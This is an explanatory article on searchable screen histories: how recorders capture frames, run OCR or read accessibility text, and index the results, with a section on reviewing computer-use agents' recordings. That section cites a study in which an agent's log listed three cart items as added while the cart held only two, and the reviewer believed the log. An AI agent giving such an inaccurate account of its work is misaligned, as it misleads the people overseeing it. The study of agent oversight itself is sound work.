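# Searching screen recordings by the text that appeared on screen

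## What a searchable screen history is

A screen history is a searchable, time-ordered record of what a computer's screen showed. Software builds one by taking screenshots as a person works, reading the text in each one, and saving that text with the time and the name of the application. The user can later search for a remembered phrase and find the moment it appeared, even if it was in a chat message the sender has since deleted or on a web page the user never bookmarked.

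A conference organiser reads on Tuesday that a hall has "a seated capacity of 140". On Friday she needs the sentence again but cannot remember whether it came by e-mail, in a chat or in a PDF. She types "seated capacity" into the search box of her screen history and gets a few small pictures, each with a time and an application's name. One from 14:32 on Tuesday shows the phrase in a chat window. She clicks on it to open the full picture, then scrolls back a minute or two to see who wrote the message and which hall it was about.

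The program did most of the work for that search on Tuesday. At 14:32 it captured a frame, which is an image of the screen or a window, stored with the time. A screenshot is a grid of coloured dots, so the program ran optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the text in the image into searchable characters. Some tools can often skip OCR, because many applications pass their text to the operating system so that screen readers can speak it to blind users. A recorder with the right permission can collect this accessibility text directly. screenpipe, an open-source recorder, takes accessibility text first and runs OCR only on applications that supply none.

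The program then split the text into tokens (in English, mostly whole words) and entered them in a full-text index, which lists the frames that contain each token, much like the index at the back of a book. Suppose the row for "seated" lists frames 212, 5031 and 5032, and the row for "capacity" lists 87, 5031, 5032 and 9410. On Friday the program reads both rows and keeps the frames that appear in both, 5031 and 5032. If the index also holds each token's position, the program can check that "capacity" comes directly after "seated". Because it doesn't have to read through the other frames, the program can search months of recording in a fraction of a second.

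Such an index matches only the words the user types. In an example from the documentation of OSpipe, a replacement search engine for screenpipe, a search for "auth discussion" misses a frame that reads "we talked about login security". Semantic search addresses this by comparing numerical representations of meaning. A model converts each passage into a list of numbers, often several hundred, and is trained to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. The program converts the query the same way and ranks the stored passages by how close their lists are to the query's. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the query's list q and the passage's list d, treated as vectors. It equals q·d / (|q||d|) and approaches 1 as the two vectors come to point in the same direction.

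A full-text search returns nothing when no frame contains the words, whereas a similarity search always returns a top result, relevant or not, unless the designer sets a cut-off. A similarity search can also rank two sums of money that differ by one digit very close together. Hit rate, which specialists in information retrieval call recall, is the share of relevant moments that a search returns. Precision is the share of returned moments that are relevant. If a phrase was on screen at ten separate moments and a search returns sixteen, eight of them correct, the hit rate is 80% and the precision is 50%.

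### The tools and their present status

Rewind, the Mac app that made searchable screen history widely known, no longer records anything. Released in 2022, it let users search in ordinary language through the text and audio that had passed through their machines. According to 9to5Mac's *Rewind Mac app shutting down following Meta’s acquisition of Limitless* (2025), its developer, Rewind AI, renamed itself Limitless about two years later and released the Pendant, a necklace with a microphone that transcribes its wearer's conversations. On 5 December 2025 the company announced that Meta had bought it. In *Limitless has been acquired by Meta* (2025), co-founder Siroker told customers that the latest Rewind update would disable all screen and audio capture from 19 December, that they could export their data, and that the Pendant would be supported through 2026.

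Microsoft's Recall is the best-known tool still in service. It is part of Windows 11 and runs on Copilot+ PCs, which have a processor for running AI models locally. It was released to the public late, after objections to its security. Microsoft describes it as an opt-in feature that regularly saves snapshots of the screen on the user's own computer. The user can search the snapshots by description or scroll through them on a timeline. If an application has attached a link to what the user was doing, a button below the snapshot reopens that place in the live document. In August 2026, Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* still treated Recall as a current feature, though its author, Cale Hunt, had several PCs that could run it and had avoided it on all of them.

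Several open-source programs do similar work:

- OpenRecall is free and runs on Windows, macOS and Linux. It applies OCR locally, and the user searches through a web page that the program serves from the same machine.
- screenpipe covers the same three systems, transcribes audio as well, and lets AI assistants query the history. Its engine is free and its desktop application typically costs $300 to $400. By its makers' estimate, continuous recording takes 5 to 10 GB of disk space a month.
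- Windrecorder, for Windows, is the work of a self-described non-professional who wanted to find things that had vanished from browser history. It indexes the pictures themselves as well as their text, so a user can search by window title, by keyword or by describing an image.
- OpenReLife is a modified copy of OpenRecall whose developers set out to replace Rewind after the shutdown. It is in an alpha state, and they have tested it only on Macs with Apple's own chips.

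The screen-memory products of 2026 came mostly from companies that wanted an AI assistant to read the history. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced Chronicle, an addition to its coding agent Codex, on 20 April. According to OpenAI's *Chronicle* documentation, the feature took screenshots, extracted their text by OCR and had a model summarise recent activity into text files that Codex could read later. While running, Chronicle deleted screenshots more than six hours old.

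OpenAI replaced Chronicle on 13 August, less than four months after its release, with Computer History, which takes no pictures (OpenAI, 2026). According to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*, Computer History uses macOS accessibility features to collect clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between applications. It holds these events for up to 48 hours and turns them into written memories, which stay on the Mac until the user deletes them. Users can search the resulting timeline but can't go back to an image of the screen, so Computer History is not a screen history as defined above.

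LUCI Desktop, which Memories.ai released on 22 September, is closer to the older tools. 林 (2026), in *Memories.ai 推 LUCI Desktop 助 AI Agent 本地處理防隱私外洩*, reported that it records the screen, converts the captures into text and numerical representations on the user's device, and gives only the user's AI agents access to the encrypted result. The company's founder, Shawn Shen, has his own agent condense each day's recording into notes.

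The saved frames matter to anyone who wants to check what happened. A second person can look at a frame again and may notice that the OCR misread a digit. Once the frame is gone, nobody can check a model's summary against it.

The older designs for such a machine kept the originals. In *As We May Think* (1945), Vannevar Bush imagined the memex, a desk that would hold all of a person's books, records and communications on microfilm. Someone adding 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill it. Bush disliked alphabetical and numerical filing and wanted the owner to link items into trails, as the mind does by association. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray proposed a "Personal Memex" as a research goal. It would record everything its owner saw and heard and return any item on request, without analysing or summarising it. Gray estimated that a lifetime's reading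 would take up about 25 GB. Because screenpipe stores pictures and sound as well as words, it would use that much within five months. At Microsoft Research, Gordon Bell digitised paper books, vinyl records and 8 mm film for a system named CyberAll, which grew into MyLifeBits. *Searching Personal Collections* (Bendersky, Metzler and colleagues, 2024) traces this work back to Bush. Two other systems, described in *Human Information Processing with the Personal Memex*, anticipated the two ways of using a present-day screen history, browsing a timeline and searching. Lifestreams (1996) arranged a person's documents as a timeline, and Stuff I've Seen (2003) let desktop users search in one place for e-mails, files and web pages they had already viewed.

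### Reviewing an agent's recording

All these systems are built on the assumption that the person searching is the person who was at the screen, which fails when an AI system does the work. A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through a screen, mouse and keyboard, "much like a human user does" (*OSWorld-Human*, 2025). In a typical design, a control program takes a screenshot and sends it to a model with the task. The model replies with an action, such as clicking a certain point or typing some text. The control program carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and repeats the cycle until the model reports that it has finished. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) call everything that manages context and action around the model the harness. They count a result as verifiable only when evidence outside the model's own narrative can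 confirm it.

An agent can leave two records of its work. One is a screen history, made up of screenshots, if the harness or a separate recorder keeps them. The other is an action log, which lists the agent's clicks, typed text and tool calls in order, with times. A reviewer checking whether the agent paid the right supplier, or sent a file to the right person, can consult either.

People who search their own past are mostly trying to find things they already know are there. For Bendersky and colleagues, the main contrast between personal collections and public ones such as the web is that the owner of a personal collection is aware of most of what it contains. Designers of personal search therefore tend to favour hit rate over precision, since the owner will recognise the right item among several wrong ones. The conference organiser knew that the sentence existed, remembered two of its words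 and could date it to within a few days. If her search had found nothing, she would have blamed the search and tried another word.

A reviewer has no memory of the events to help decide whether an empty result means that the OCR misread the text, that no frame captured it, or that the event never happened. Choosing search terms is also harder. The reviewer usually has the instruction the agent received and can search for the names and amounts in it. But if the agent pasted in the wrong account number, that number may not appear in the instruction, and the reviewer would have no reason to search for it.

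People do miss such errors, even when they have screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of twelve employees of a large technology firm using Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that shows each action as text and links many of the actions to screenshots. Each participant ran three tasks at once. Excluding runs that had technical problems or ran out of time, person and agent together got the result wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the saving from an aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read and believed the log, which listed three items as added, but the cart in the browser held only two.

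The researchers had picked tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these counts don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. They do show that a reviewer can have the right evidence available and still accept a wrong account of it. Participants also found it tiring to return to the mass of text and screenshots, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. In a later study, also with twelve people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident than before that the agent was right.

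Better tools help when the reviewer has a definite question. In a study reported in *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done in a long run, taking an average of 90 seconds per question with the new interface and 145 with an existing dashboard. The researchers supplied the questions, so the study measured how quickly people could look something up, not whether they would have thought to ask. *HANSEL* (2026) argues that most aids for checking a web agent leave the user to read passively through logs, screenshots and links. Text search lets a reviewer examine the same material more actively, provided the reviewer can name a value, a recipient or an amount to start from.

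Even a correct match may show a value that the application never kept. Suppose an agent types 2,830 into a payment form, then corrects it to 2,380 before submitting. The history may hold frames with both numbers, but only 2,380 is the committed value, the one the application saved or sent. *VeriCUA* (2026), which describes an automated checker for computer-use agents, distinguishes three kinds of evidence. Old frames and logged actions record what the agent observed and attempted, a new screenshot shows the current interface, and files, databases and stored settings can retain effects that the interface does not display. A screen history supplies the old frames, so a reviewer who needs the committed value may have to open the payment record.

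## Capturing the screen and storing the frames

A screen history holds both the mistyped 2,830 and the corrected 2,380 only if the recorder captured each number while it was on screen, at a resolution that keeps the digits legible, and kept the frames on disk until someone searched for them. This depends on settings that someone chose before the agent opened the payment form. Capturing and keeping frames uses storage and battery power, and every tool misses some text to limit both.

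A designer first has to choose whether to capture the whole screen or only the window in use. The 2024 preview of Recall took screenshots of the full desktop, according to Simon Willison's *My Twitter thread figuring out the AI features in Microsoft's Recall*. If an agent has an invoice open beside a payment form, a full-desktop frame shows both, so a reviewer can compare the account numbers. The frame also includes any notifications on screen, even if they are unrelated to either window.

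Capturing only one window reduces the number of pixels the recorder has to read and store, by half if the window fills half the screen. It also keeps text from different programs apart, so a search for two words won't match a frame that had one in an e-mail and the other in a spreadsheet. But the recorder loses whatever was in the other windows or on a second monitor. Some designs capture the whole desktop and save the name of the active application along with it. Rewind could do this because it used programming interfaces to determine which app was in focus, according to *Rewind wants to revamp how you remember, with millions from a16z*.

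### When to take a picture

The simplest recorders take screenshots on a timer. rem, an open-source Mac program that jasonjmcghee describes as very alpha in *Remember everything*, takes one every two seconds. Retrace, also for the Mac, has the same default but lets the user choose an interval from one to sixty seconds. Rewind also used a two-second interval when Numeric Citizen tried it in 2023 and asked for a way to change it in *Rewinding 30 Days of My Experience with Rewind for Mac*.

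Suppose a recorder takes a frame every T seconds and a piece of text stays on screen for d seconds. If the text appears at a random moment relative to the timer, the wait until the next frame is equally likely to be any length from 0 to T. The recorder catches the text if that wait is shorter than d, so

P(capture) = min(1, d/T).

If the recorder saves a frame every two seconds, a confirmation message that lasts one second has a 50% chance of being captured. Anything that stays on screen for at least the full interval will appear in at least one frame.

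| Time on screen | Frame every 1 s | Every 2 s | Every 5 s | Every 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 50% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 1 s | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 s | 100% | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| 5 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A timer is even less likely to capture everything a reviewer needs when they need a complete set. If an agent pays twenty invoices and each payment produces a one-second confirmation, a timer that captures the screen every two seconds catches ten of them on average. The chance that it catches all twenty is (1/2)^20, or less than one in a million. A reviewer who finds eleven confirmations therefore can't conclude that the other nine payments failed.

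This arithmetic assumes random timing, which is reasonable for a person but less so for software. An agent that repeats its cycle exactly every four seconds would stay synchronized with a two-second timer, so the recorder would catch either every confirmation or none. Slightly randomizing the timer's interval removes the problem.

Shorter intervals require more processing. In an eight-hour day, a two-second timer produces 14,400 frames and a one-second timer 28,800. Retrace needs 200 to 500 milliseconds of OCR per frame, so reading all 14,400 would take between 48 minutes and two hours. Many of these frames are duplicates, because the screen often stays unchanged for long stretches, so Retrace drops them before OCR begins.

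A blinking cursor or the clock in the menu bar can make two otherwise duplicate frames differ. Masking both and keeping any frame with another change is safer than ignoring all small differences, because a small difference can matter. The correction from 2,830 to 2,380 alters only two digits. If each digit takes up 10 by 16 pixels, the two cover 320 of the roughly 2.07 million pixels on a 1920 × 1080 screen, about 0.015%. A filter that discards any frame with less than 0.1% of its pixels changed would lose the correction.

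Recall checks the screen for changes on a timer. The 2024 text of Microsoft's *Manage Recall* gave the interval as five seconds, with a snapshot saved only if the screen differed from the previous one. By January 2026, Microsoft had replaced the number with the word "periodically". At five-second intervals, a confirmation message shown for one second has a 20% chance of being captured. Outsiders can't calculate the chance for the current version. The test for change saves space but doesn't make capture more likely. If a confirmation replaces a form and the form returns before the next check, Recall finds the same form both times and saves nothing new.

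A recorder can do better by taking a picture when something happens, such as a click, a press of the Enter key or a page load. The operating system can report many of these events. An agent's harness sends the clicks itself, so it can schedule a picture for each one.

The delay between a click and the screenshot strongly affects whether a brief message is captured. Suppose a confirmation lasts one second and is equally likely to appear at any moment from 0.2 to 1.7 seconds after the click. A picture taken at the instant of the click shows only the old page. A picture taken one second later has a 0.8/1.5, or 53%, chance of catching the message, hardly better than the two-second timer. Adding another picture at two seconds catches all the rest. At 300 clicks an hour, two pictures per click produce 600 frames, a third of what the timer would take. If the recorder can detect the page change and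 respond within a second, one picture per click is enough.

The usual agent loop takes one screenshot after each action, so neither the model nor a later reviewer sees a message that appears and disappears before that screenshot. Event triggers also miss text that arrives unprompted, such as an incoming chat message, unless the recorder can detect changes in the window where it appears. Adding a slow timer to the event triggers catches some of this text. At a ten-second interval, it would record every unprompted message that stayed up for at least ten seconds, and one in ten of those that lasted a second.

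### Resolution, images and video

An uncompressed 1920 × 1080 frame takes up 6.2 MB at three bytes per pixel, one for each colour channel (Stanford lecture slides on video, 2025). A day's 14,400 frames would fill about 90 GB.

Halving the width and height of each frame cuts the number of pixels to a quarter, but it also shrinks a digit ten pixels high to five, and the openings that distinguish a 3 from an 8 may disappear. A recorder can keep the index as good as before by running OCR on the full-size frame and storing a smaller copy, but a person who opens the stored copy to check a digit may be unable to read it.

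Most of the saving has to come from compression. The simplest way is to store each frame as a separate image file, such as a JPEG. Video compression saves more space by storing one frame in full and, for those that follow, mainly what has changed. In an example from Stanford's slides, a 20-second clip at 30 frames a second takes about 3.5 GB raw, 404 MB as JPEGs and 26.6 MB in the common H.264 video format. The slides list the H.264 file as 133 times smaller than the raw clip and 8 times smaller than the JPEGs, but the sizes given make it about 15 times smaller than the JPEGs.

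rem and Retrace store their frames as video, which suits screen recordings because so much of a screen stays still. But the frames in a video depend on one another. To show one, the program has to start decoding at the last complete frame before it, and to delete one, it generally has to rewrite part of the file. Recall saves snapshots rather than continuous video, and Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space* explains how to delete a single snapshot from the search results.

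### Why OCR should come first

JPEG, H.264 and its successor H.265 (HEVC) are normally lossy, so the decoded picture differs slightly from the original. They divide the picture into blocks, describe each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and round off the fine ones most heavily, because the eye is less sensitive to them. The edges of small letters consist largely of fine patterns, so heavy rounding can make a 3 look like an 8 or blur a decimal point into the background. Most video also stores colour at half the resolution in each direction, so red digits on a grey button lose more detail than black ones on white.

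A recorder that runs OCR on the compressed video passes any such damage into the index. If the program reads 2,880 where the screen showed 2,380, a search for the right number won't find the frame, and the user has no hint that it exists. Retrace avoids this by running OCR on uncompressed frames. After removing duplicates, it sends each captured frame both to OCR, which extracts the text for a database, and to an encoder, which stores the frame as HEVC video.

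The accuracy OCR would lose by working from the video depends on the encoder's settings and the size of the text. A builder can measure the loss by running the same OCR on a few hundred frames before and after encoding and comparing the numbers it extracts. The loss is likely to be worst when the screen is moving. Numeric Citizen found Rewind's stored pictures surprisingly good, but fuzzier when things moved fast. Scrolling quickly through a list of transactions produces such frames.

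OCR can be postponed as long as it runs before the screenshots are converted to video. venatir's *Extracting Your Own Data From Rewind.ai's Encrypted Vault* describes a home-made recorder that saves plain screenshots while a laptop runs on battery and leaves OCR, indexing and video conversion until it is plugged in. The original screenshots have to stay on the disk until then. If each were about 0.67 MB, like the JPEGs in the Stanford example, capturing one every two seconds for a full working day would need nearly 10 GB of temporary space. Nothing from that day would be searchable by its text until the laptop was plugged in that evening.

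### What Rewind's ratio compared

When Rewind launched in November 2022, its developer, Dan Siroker, advertised a much higher compression ratio than 133 to 1. He wrote in *Howdy Product Hunt* that the app compressed "raw recording data" by up to 3,750 times without major loss of quality, for example from 10.5 GB to 2.8 MB. Those sizes do give a ratio of 3,750, but Siroker did not define "raw" or say how long the 10.5 GB recording was, and the ratio means little without at least one of those details.

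The 10.5 GB could refer to three different things. It could be uncompressed video at 30 frames a second. At 6.2 MB a frame, that is about 1,700 frames, or 56 seconds. It could be the uncompressed frames that Rewind actually took, one every two seconds, in which case the same number of frames covers 56 minutes. Or it could be an ordinary screen recording that was already compressed, which would last a little over two hours at the H.264 rate in the Stanford example. AppleInsider's *Rewind app wants your Mac to record every moment of your life* encouraged this last reading by comparing the claim with the size of typical screen recordings.

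Each reading implies a different amount of storage per month, which can be checked against what users found. The table assumes a 1920 × 1080 screen in use for eight hours a day, thirty days a month.

| What the 10.5 GB was | Time covered | Rewind's storage per hour | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed video, 30 frames a second | 56 seconds | 180 MB | 43 GB |
| Uncompressed frames, one every 2 seconds | 56 minutes | 3 MB | 0.7 GB |
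| H.264 video, 30 frames a second | 2.2 hours | 1.3 MB | 0.3 GB |

Numeric Citizen's recordings used 6 GB in a month, without audio and usually with recording switched off for YouTube. Fresh van Root's *Early Review of Rewind* reported about 2.5 GB in roughly two weeks. In The Sweet Setup's *A First Look at Rewind.ai*, the app predicted about 14 GB a month, and the reviewer had used 24 GB in two months. These figures range from about 5 to 14 GB a month.

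The first reading seems unlikely because it would mean that ordinary users got three to eight times better compression than the advertised maximum. The second fits best. Many Macs have far more pixels than the table assumes, and on a screen with four times as many, the same claim works out to about 3 GB a month, not far below what the lighter users saw. The third reading would put the advertised case at least fifteen times below anyone's actual use, and it is hard to reconcile with the word "raw".

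If the second reading is right, the ratio of 3,750 to 1 came from a very still screen. Each frame would average only 1.7 kB, which is possible when someone reads a document and almost nothing moves. Numeric Citizen's 6 GB, spread over eight-hour days, comes to about 14 kB a frame. The 15-inch MacBook Air in that test has a 2880 × 1864 screen, so the ratio was roughly 1,200 to 1. Most of that compression comes from the screen staying still. Neither ratio includes the further sixty-fold reduction from taking one picture every two seconds instead of thirty every second.

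Gigabytes per month are more useful than a ratio for planning disk space. Siroker promised that even Apple's smallest drive could hold years of recordings. If it held nothing else, a 256 GB drive would last three and a half years at 6 GB a month, or a year and a half at 14 GB a month. venatir ended up with about 400 GB of video and audio. Estimates for current tools vary as widely. Besides the 5 to 10 GB a month mentioned earlier, screenpipe has given a figure of 20 to 30 GB with H.265.

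### Battery and hardware

Users complained more about power than storage. Siroker wrote that Rewind used nearly every part of Apple's chips to avoid taxing the processor and memory, and that running it felt "virtually imperceptible". Numeric Citizen agreed that the Mac did not feel slower, but it ran hotter, processor use rose from about 15% to 30%, and the battery drained by around 10% an hour, twice the usual rate. venatir's 16-inch MacBook Pro lasted three hours with Rewind running, when twelve or more would have been normal. venatir blamed the app for working as hard on battery as on mains power. These reports come from only two users, and screen capture may not account for all of the drain, because Rewind could also record and transcribe audio.

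Microsoft dealt with the load by restricting Recall to Copilot+ PCs, whose AI processors must be capable of 40 trillion operations a second. The PC also needs 16 GB of memory, eight logical processors and a 256 GB drive, with at least 50 GB free before the user can turn Recall on. Recall stops saving snapshots whenever free space falls below 25 GB, and a reviewer could easily mistake the resulting gap for a period in which nothing happened.

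### How long to keep the frames

Recall limits its history by size and, optionally, by age. The default size depends on the drive: 25 GB on a 256 GB drive, 75 GB on a 512 GB drive, and 150 GB on a drive of 1 TB or more. Users can choose a smaller allocation, down to 10 GB on a 256 GB drive, and can set a maximum age of 30, 60, 90 or 180 days. When the space runs out, Recall deletes the oldest snapshots first. According to press reports of the 2024 announcement, 25 GB holds about three months of snapshots.

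With only a size limit, you can't predict how far back the history will reach, because a busy screen fills the space faster than a quiet one. At the rates Rewind's users reported, 25 GB would last from under two months to nearly five. An age limit makes the earliest date predictable only if there is enough space for all the frames recorded within that limit. A company that wants to check an agent's payments should base the age limit on how late a dispute can arise. If a supplier takes 60 days to notice a missing payment, the relevant frames will already have been deleted under a 30-day limit.

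Leaving the age limit unset is risky because Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens then. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, Recall keeps snapshots until the storage is full. The description of the policy, *Set maximum duration for storing snapshots used by Recall*, gives a default of 90 days unless the user picks another figure. Administrators can avoid this uncertainty by setting the limit explicitly.

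Longer histories take up more disk space and can also cause performance problems. In *Creating my own Rewind alternative*, a daily user of Rewind since 2022 reports crashes and slow searches with a year of recordings. Rewind let users keep anything from one week to everything, and for someone looking up old links and file names, a longer history may be worth the occasional slow search.

An organisation can also lose all its frames at once. Microsoft warns that when an administrator turns on the Windows policy that stops Recall from saving snapshots, Windows deletes the snapshots already on the machine. A company that turned on this policy in response to an agent's mistake would delete the snapshots that recorded it.

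## Turning frames into a text index

A saved frame isn't searchable until software has extracted its text. Suppose an agent is paying an invoice and the recorder captures the payment form, which shows an amount, 1,250.00, and an email address for the payment notice, ana.ruiz@mill-parts.example. Before a reviewer can find this frame by typing either value, the recorder has to locate the text, recognise the characters, put the words in order and split them into tokens. A mistake at any step can cause a search to miss the frame.

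### Reading the picture

An OCR engine first detects text by marking the areas of the picture that seem to contain writing. This used to be harder on a screen than on paper. Chang, Yeh and Miller (2011) explained in *Associating the Visual Representation of User Interfaces with their Internal Structures* that engines of the time were designed for scans of 150 to 300 dots per inch, with a white background and simple columns. Screens had 72 or 96 dots per inch, coloured backgrounds and text in any position. Many laptop screens now have more than 200 dots per inch, but a 24-inch monitor at 1920 × 1080 still has about 92.

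To recognise the characters, a typical modern engine then scales each line to a standard height and passes it to a neural network, which estimates how likely each character is at each position. Many engines also favour sequences that form common words. This can help them read "payment" correctly when the m looks like "rn", but it can't help them choose between 1,250 and 1,260. Engines also differ in how often they misread digits, and the same recorder may use different engines on different operating systems. screenpipe uses Apple's engine on a Mac, Microsoft's on Windows and the open-source Tesseract elsewhere.

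The result is a set of boxes, each with its text and coordinates, which the program has to arrange in reading order. For example, suppose two windows are side by side. The left one shows "a seated" on one line and "capacity of 140" on the next, and the right one shows "Invoice 7731" and "due Friday" at the same heights. If the program reads straight across, it produces "a seated Invoice 7731 capacity of 140 due Friday", and a search for the phrase "seated capacity" fails even though every character is correct.

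Reading each column to the bottom before starting the next solves that problem but causes another in forms, where the labels are often in one column and the values in the next. "Amount" and "1,250.00" could end up dozens of tokens apart. If the recorder saved the windows' boundaries, it can keep each window's text separate, but within a window it has to infer the reading order from gaps and alignment. Some of its mistakes won't matter if users can search for two words within, say, ten tokens of each other.

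### Taking the text from the application

Accessibility text avoids recognition errors because the application supplies the characters itself. Laadan, Baratto and colleagues (2007) considered OCR for *DejaView*, a Linux prototype, but found the available engines too slow and inaccurate for ordinary desktop text, so they built its index from accessibility text instead. Their program registered with the desktop much as a screen reader does and received a notification whenever text appeared or changed. It stored the new text in a searchable database along with the application's name, the window, whether that window was in focus and how long the text stayed on screen.

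DejaView received a notification when text changed, so it didn't need a timer and could index a confirmation that lasted only half a second. It recorded the display by logging the commands that drew the screen, and replayed them on request. A search returned a gallery of screenshots, and the user could restore the whole session from any point in the record, with its programs and files as they had been. In *Capture*, Laadan, Shu and Nieh (2012) later described a recorder that tracked text in background windows as well as the one in front.

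Accessibility text comes from the application's internal structure, which doesn't always match the picture. Chang and colleagues found a date stored as "Friday, April 15, 2011 10:48:27 PM ET" that could appear on screen as "Today, 10:48PM". A user who remembers "Today" would search for a word that the accessibility text doesn't contain. OCR and accessibility text tend to fail in different places:

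| On the screen | Accessibility text | OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Remote desktop | Often only the viewer's own menus and title | Reads the remote text |
| Scanned invoice or photograph | Usually nothing, or a short description | Reads it if it is sharp enough |
| Custom-drawn control | Often nothing | Reads its label |
| Text below the visible part of a page | May include it | Cannot read it |
| Long name cut off by dots | Often the full name | Reads only the visible part |

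Hidden text is a particular problem when reviewers use the history to judge what an agent did. If a payment page has a warning near the bottom and the agent never scrolls down, the accessibility text may still contain the warning. A reviewer who searches for the warning will find the frame and may conclude that the agent ignored it, even though an agent working from screenshots would never have seen it. Chang and colleagues therefore labelled each element as visible, covered by another window, or not meant to be seen. A recorder could save the same label with the text and let reviewers search only what was visible.

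Many applications supply incomplete accessibility information. In *Screen2AX* (Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues, 2025), people inspected 99 popular free Mac apps and rated the information as full in 36.4% of them, partial in 45.9% and absent in 17.7%. A random sample of 452 Mac apps did worse, although the paper gives two sets of figures for it, with the share lacking any information at 40% in the text and 32.7% in the table. An app could be rated partial just because an element's position was wrong, so these figures don't show how many apps leave out text. The raters also didn't check the elements' descriptions, so even a "full" app may have gaps.

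### Combining the two sources

screenpipe's *100x less resource usage, 100% data accuracy* announced the program's switch to accessibility text, after users complained about the quality of the OCR and the load on their machines. The "100%" is the developer's own figure, and the reformatted date is the kind of case it leaves out. According to the documentation for screenpipe, the program saves a picture of the whole monitor after an event such as a click, but collects accessibility text only from the focused window. It runs OCR on the picture only if that text is empty, and records which of the two sources it used.

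The test for empty text catches remote desktops and games that supply no text, but it can miss partial failures. If a window supplies its menus and button labels but shows the invoice as an image, the accessibility text isn't empty, so OCR never runs and the amount never enters the index. Similarly, a remote-desktop viewer that supplies just its own title could keep the whole remote session out of the index. An invoice open beside the payment form also appears in the picture, but its text is missing because its window isn't focused.

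A safer design would run OCR on every frame and keep both the OCR text and the accessibility text. By the documentation's estimates, event-driven capture produces about 3,840 frames in eight hours, and OCR takes 100 to 500 milliseconds per frame, which adds up to between 6 and 32 minutes of processing a day. If that is too much, the system could run OCR only on frames from payment systems and e-mail, where a missing value matters most. The reviewer can also compare the two texts. If 1,250.00 appears in the accessibility text but not in the OCR text, either the OCR engine misread it or it wasn't visible, and the saved picture will usually show which.

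### Removing repeats and storing the text

After the recorder drops frames with identical pixels, many of the remaining frames still contain nearly identical text. A payment form that stays open for a minute while an advertisement moves beside it may produce thirty frames with the same words. Storing each copy wastes space and fills the search results with repeats.

One way to remove duplicate frames is to compare the different tokens in two frames and divide the number they share by the number that appear in either. If a page has 200 different tokens and one changes from 2,830 to 2,380, the frames share 199 out of 201, or 99%. A program that discards any frame with more than 95% overlap would lose that change. It is safer to merge frames only when their text is exactly the same, and to keep the first and last times it appeared. This rule leaves some duplicates because OCR sometimes reads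 an unchanged screen slightly differently from one frame to the next, but it doesn't lose corrections that the engine has read properly.

The program then saves the text so that it can find the image the text came from. For example, Stanford, Khatri and Moore (2024), in *Forensic Applications of Microsoft Recall*, found that the database in the 2024 preview of Recall had one table for the OCR text and another for window events. An identifier linked each text to a window title, a time and the name of the image file. When the investigators ran commands in a terminal window, both the commands and their output appeared in the text table.

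The preview saved OCR text only when it took a snapshot, but it recorded window title changes more often. If a web page briefly changed its title to "Payment sent" between snapshots, the title could be recorded even though the page's text was not. These details may not hold for the released version. According to Securelist's *The king is dead, long live the king!*, the main database is now encrypted, and there was no publicly known way to decrypt it directly.

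### Splitting the text into tokens

Many local tools keep their text in SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside other programs, and search it with an extension named FTS5. APSW's *Full text search*, the manual of a Python library for SQLite, explains that FTS5 splits both the stored text and the query into tokens, then looks for tokens that match exactly. The way a program splits "1,250.00" therefore determines which searches can find it.

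Unless the designer chooses another tokenizer, FTS5 uses one named unicode61. Its default setting, which a user quotes from the manual in *fts5 does not treat left half ring character as token*, keeps letters, numbers and a group of private-use characters. Most other characters act as separators, including commas, full stops, hyphens, currency signs and the @ sign. Feldroy (2025), in *SQLite FTS5 Tokenizers unicode61 and ascii*, ran the tokenizer on some sample text, and it split "v1.2" into "v1" and "2", and "SQLITE_ERROR" into "sqlite" and "error". By the same rule, the two values on the payment form become:

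- 1,250.00 → 1 | 250 | 00
- ana.ruiz@mill-parts.example → ana | ruiz | mill | parts | example

A search for 1250 looks for the single token "1250". The frame has no such token, so the search returns nothing, even though the agent paid that amount. The schema in screenpipe's documentation creates its index without naming a tokenizer, so it uses the default and would miss the frame too.

#### Phrase queries

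If the reviewer types 1,250.00 with its punctuation, the search box should automatically put the query in double quotation marks. FTS5 then looks for 1, 250 and 00 in consecutive positions and finds the frame. Without the quotation marks, FTS5 reports a syntax error because it doesn't allow a comma or a full stop in an unquoted word.

A phrase query ignores the punctuation, so it still matches if the OCR has inserted a space after the comma or if a German page shows the amount as 1.250,00. But it also matches longer numbers that contain the same run of tokens. A search for "250.00" returns 1,250.00, and a search for "1,250" returns 1,250,000. Because the minus sign is also a separator, the query matches both a payment of 1,250.00 and a refund of −1,250.00.

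Addresses have the same weakness. The address ana.ruiz@mill.parts.example has a dot where the supplier's has a hyphen and could belong to someone else, yet it produces the same five tokens. If the agent sent the notice there, a search for the right address would still return the frame, and a reviewer who looked only at the list of results would conclude that the notice had gone to the supplier.

#### Trigram tokens

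FTS5 also includes a trigram tokenizer, which splits the text into every run of three characters and keeps the spaces and punctuation. The amount 1,250.00 becomes "1,2", ",25", "250", "50.", "0.0" and ".00". A reviewer can find an email address by searching for part of it, such as "ruiz@mill". The hyphenated domain also no longer matches the dotted one.

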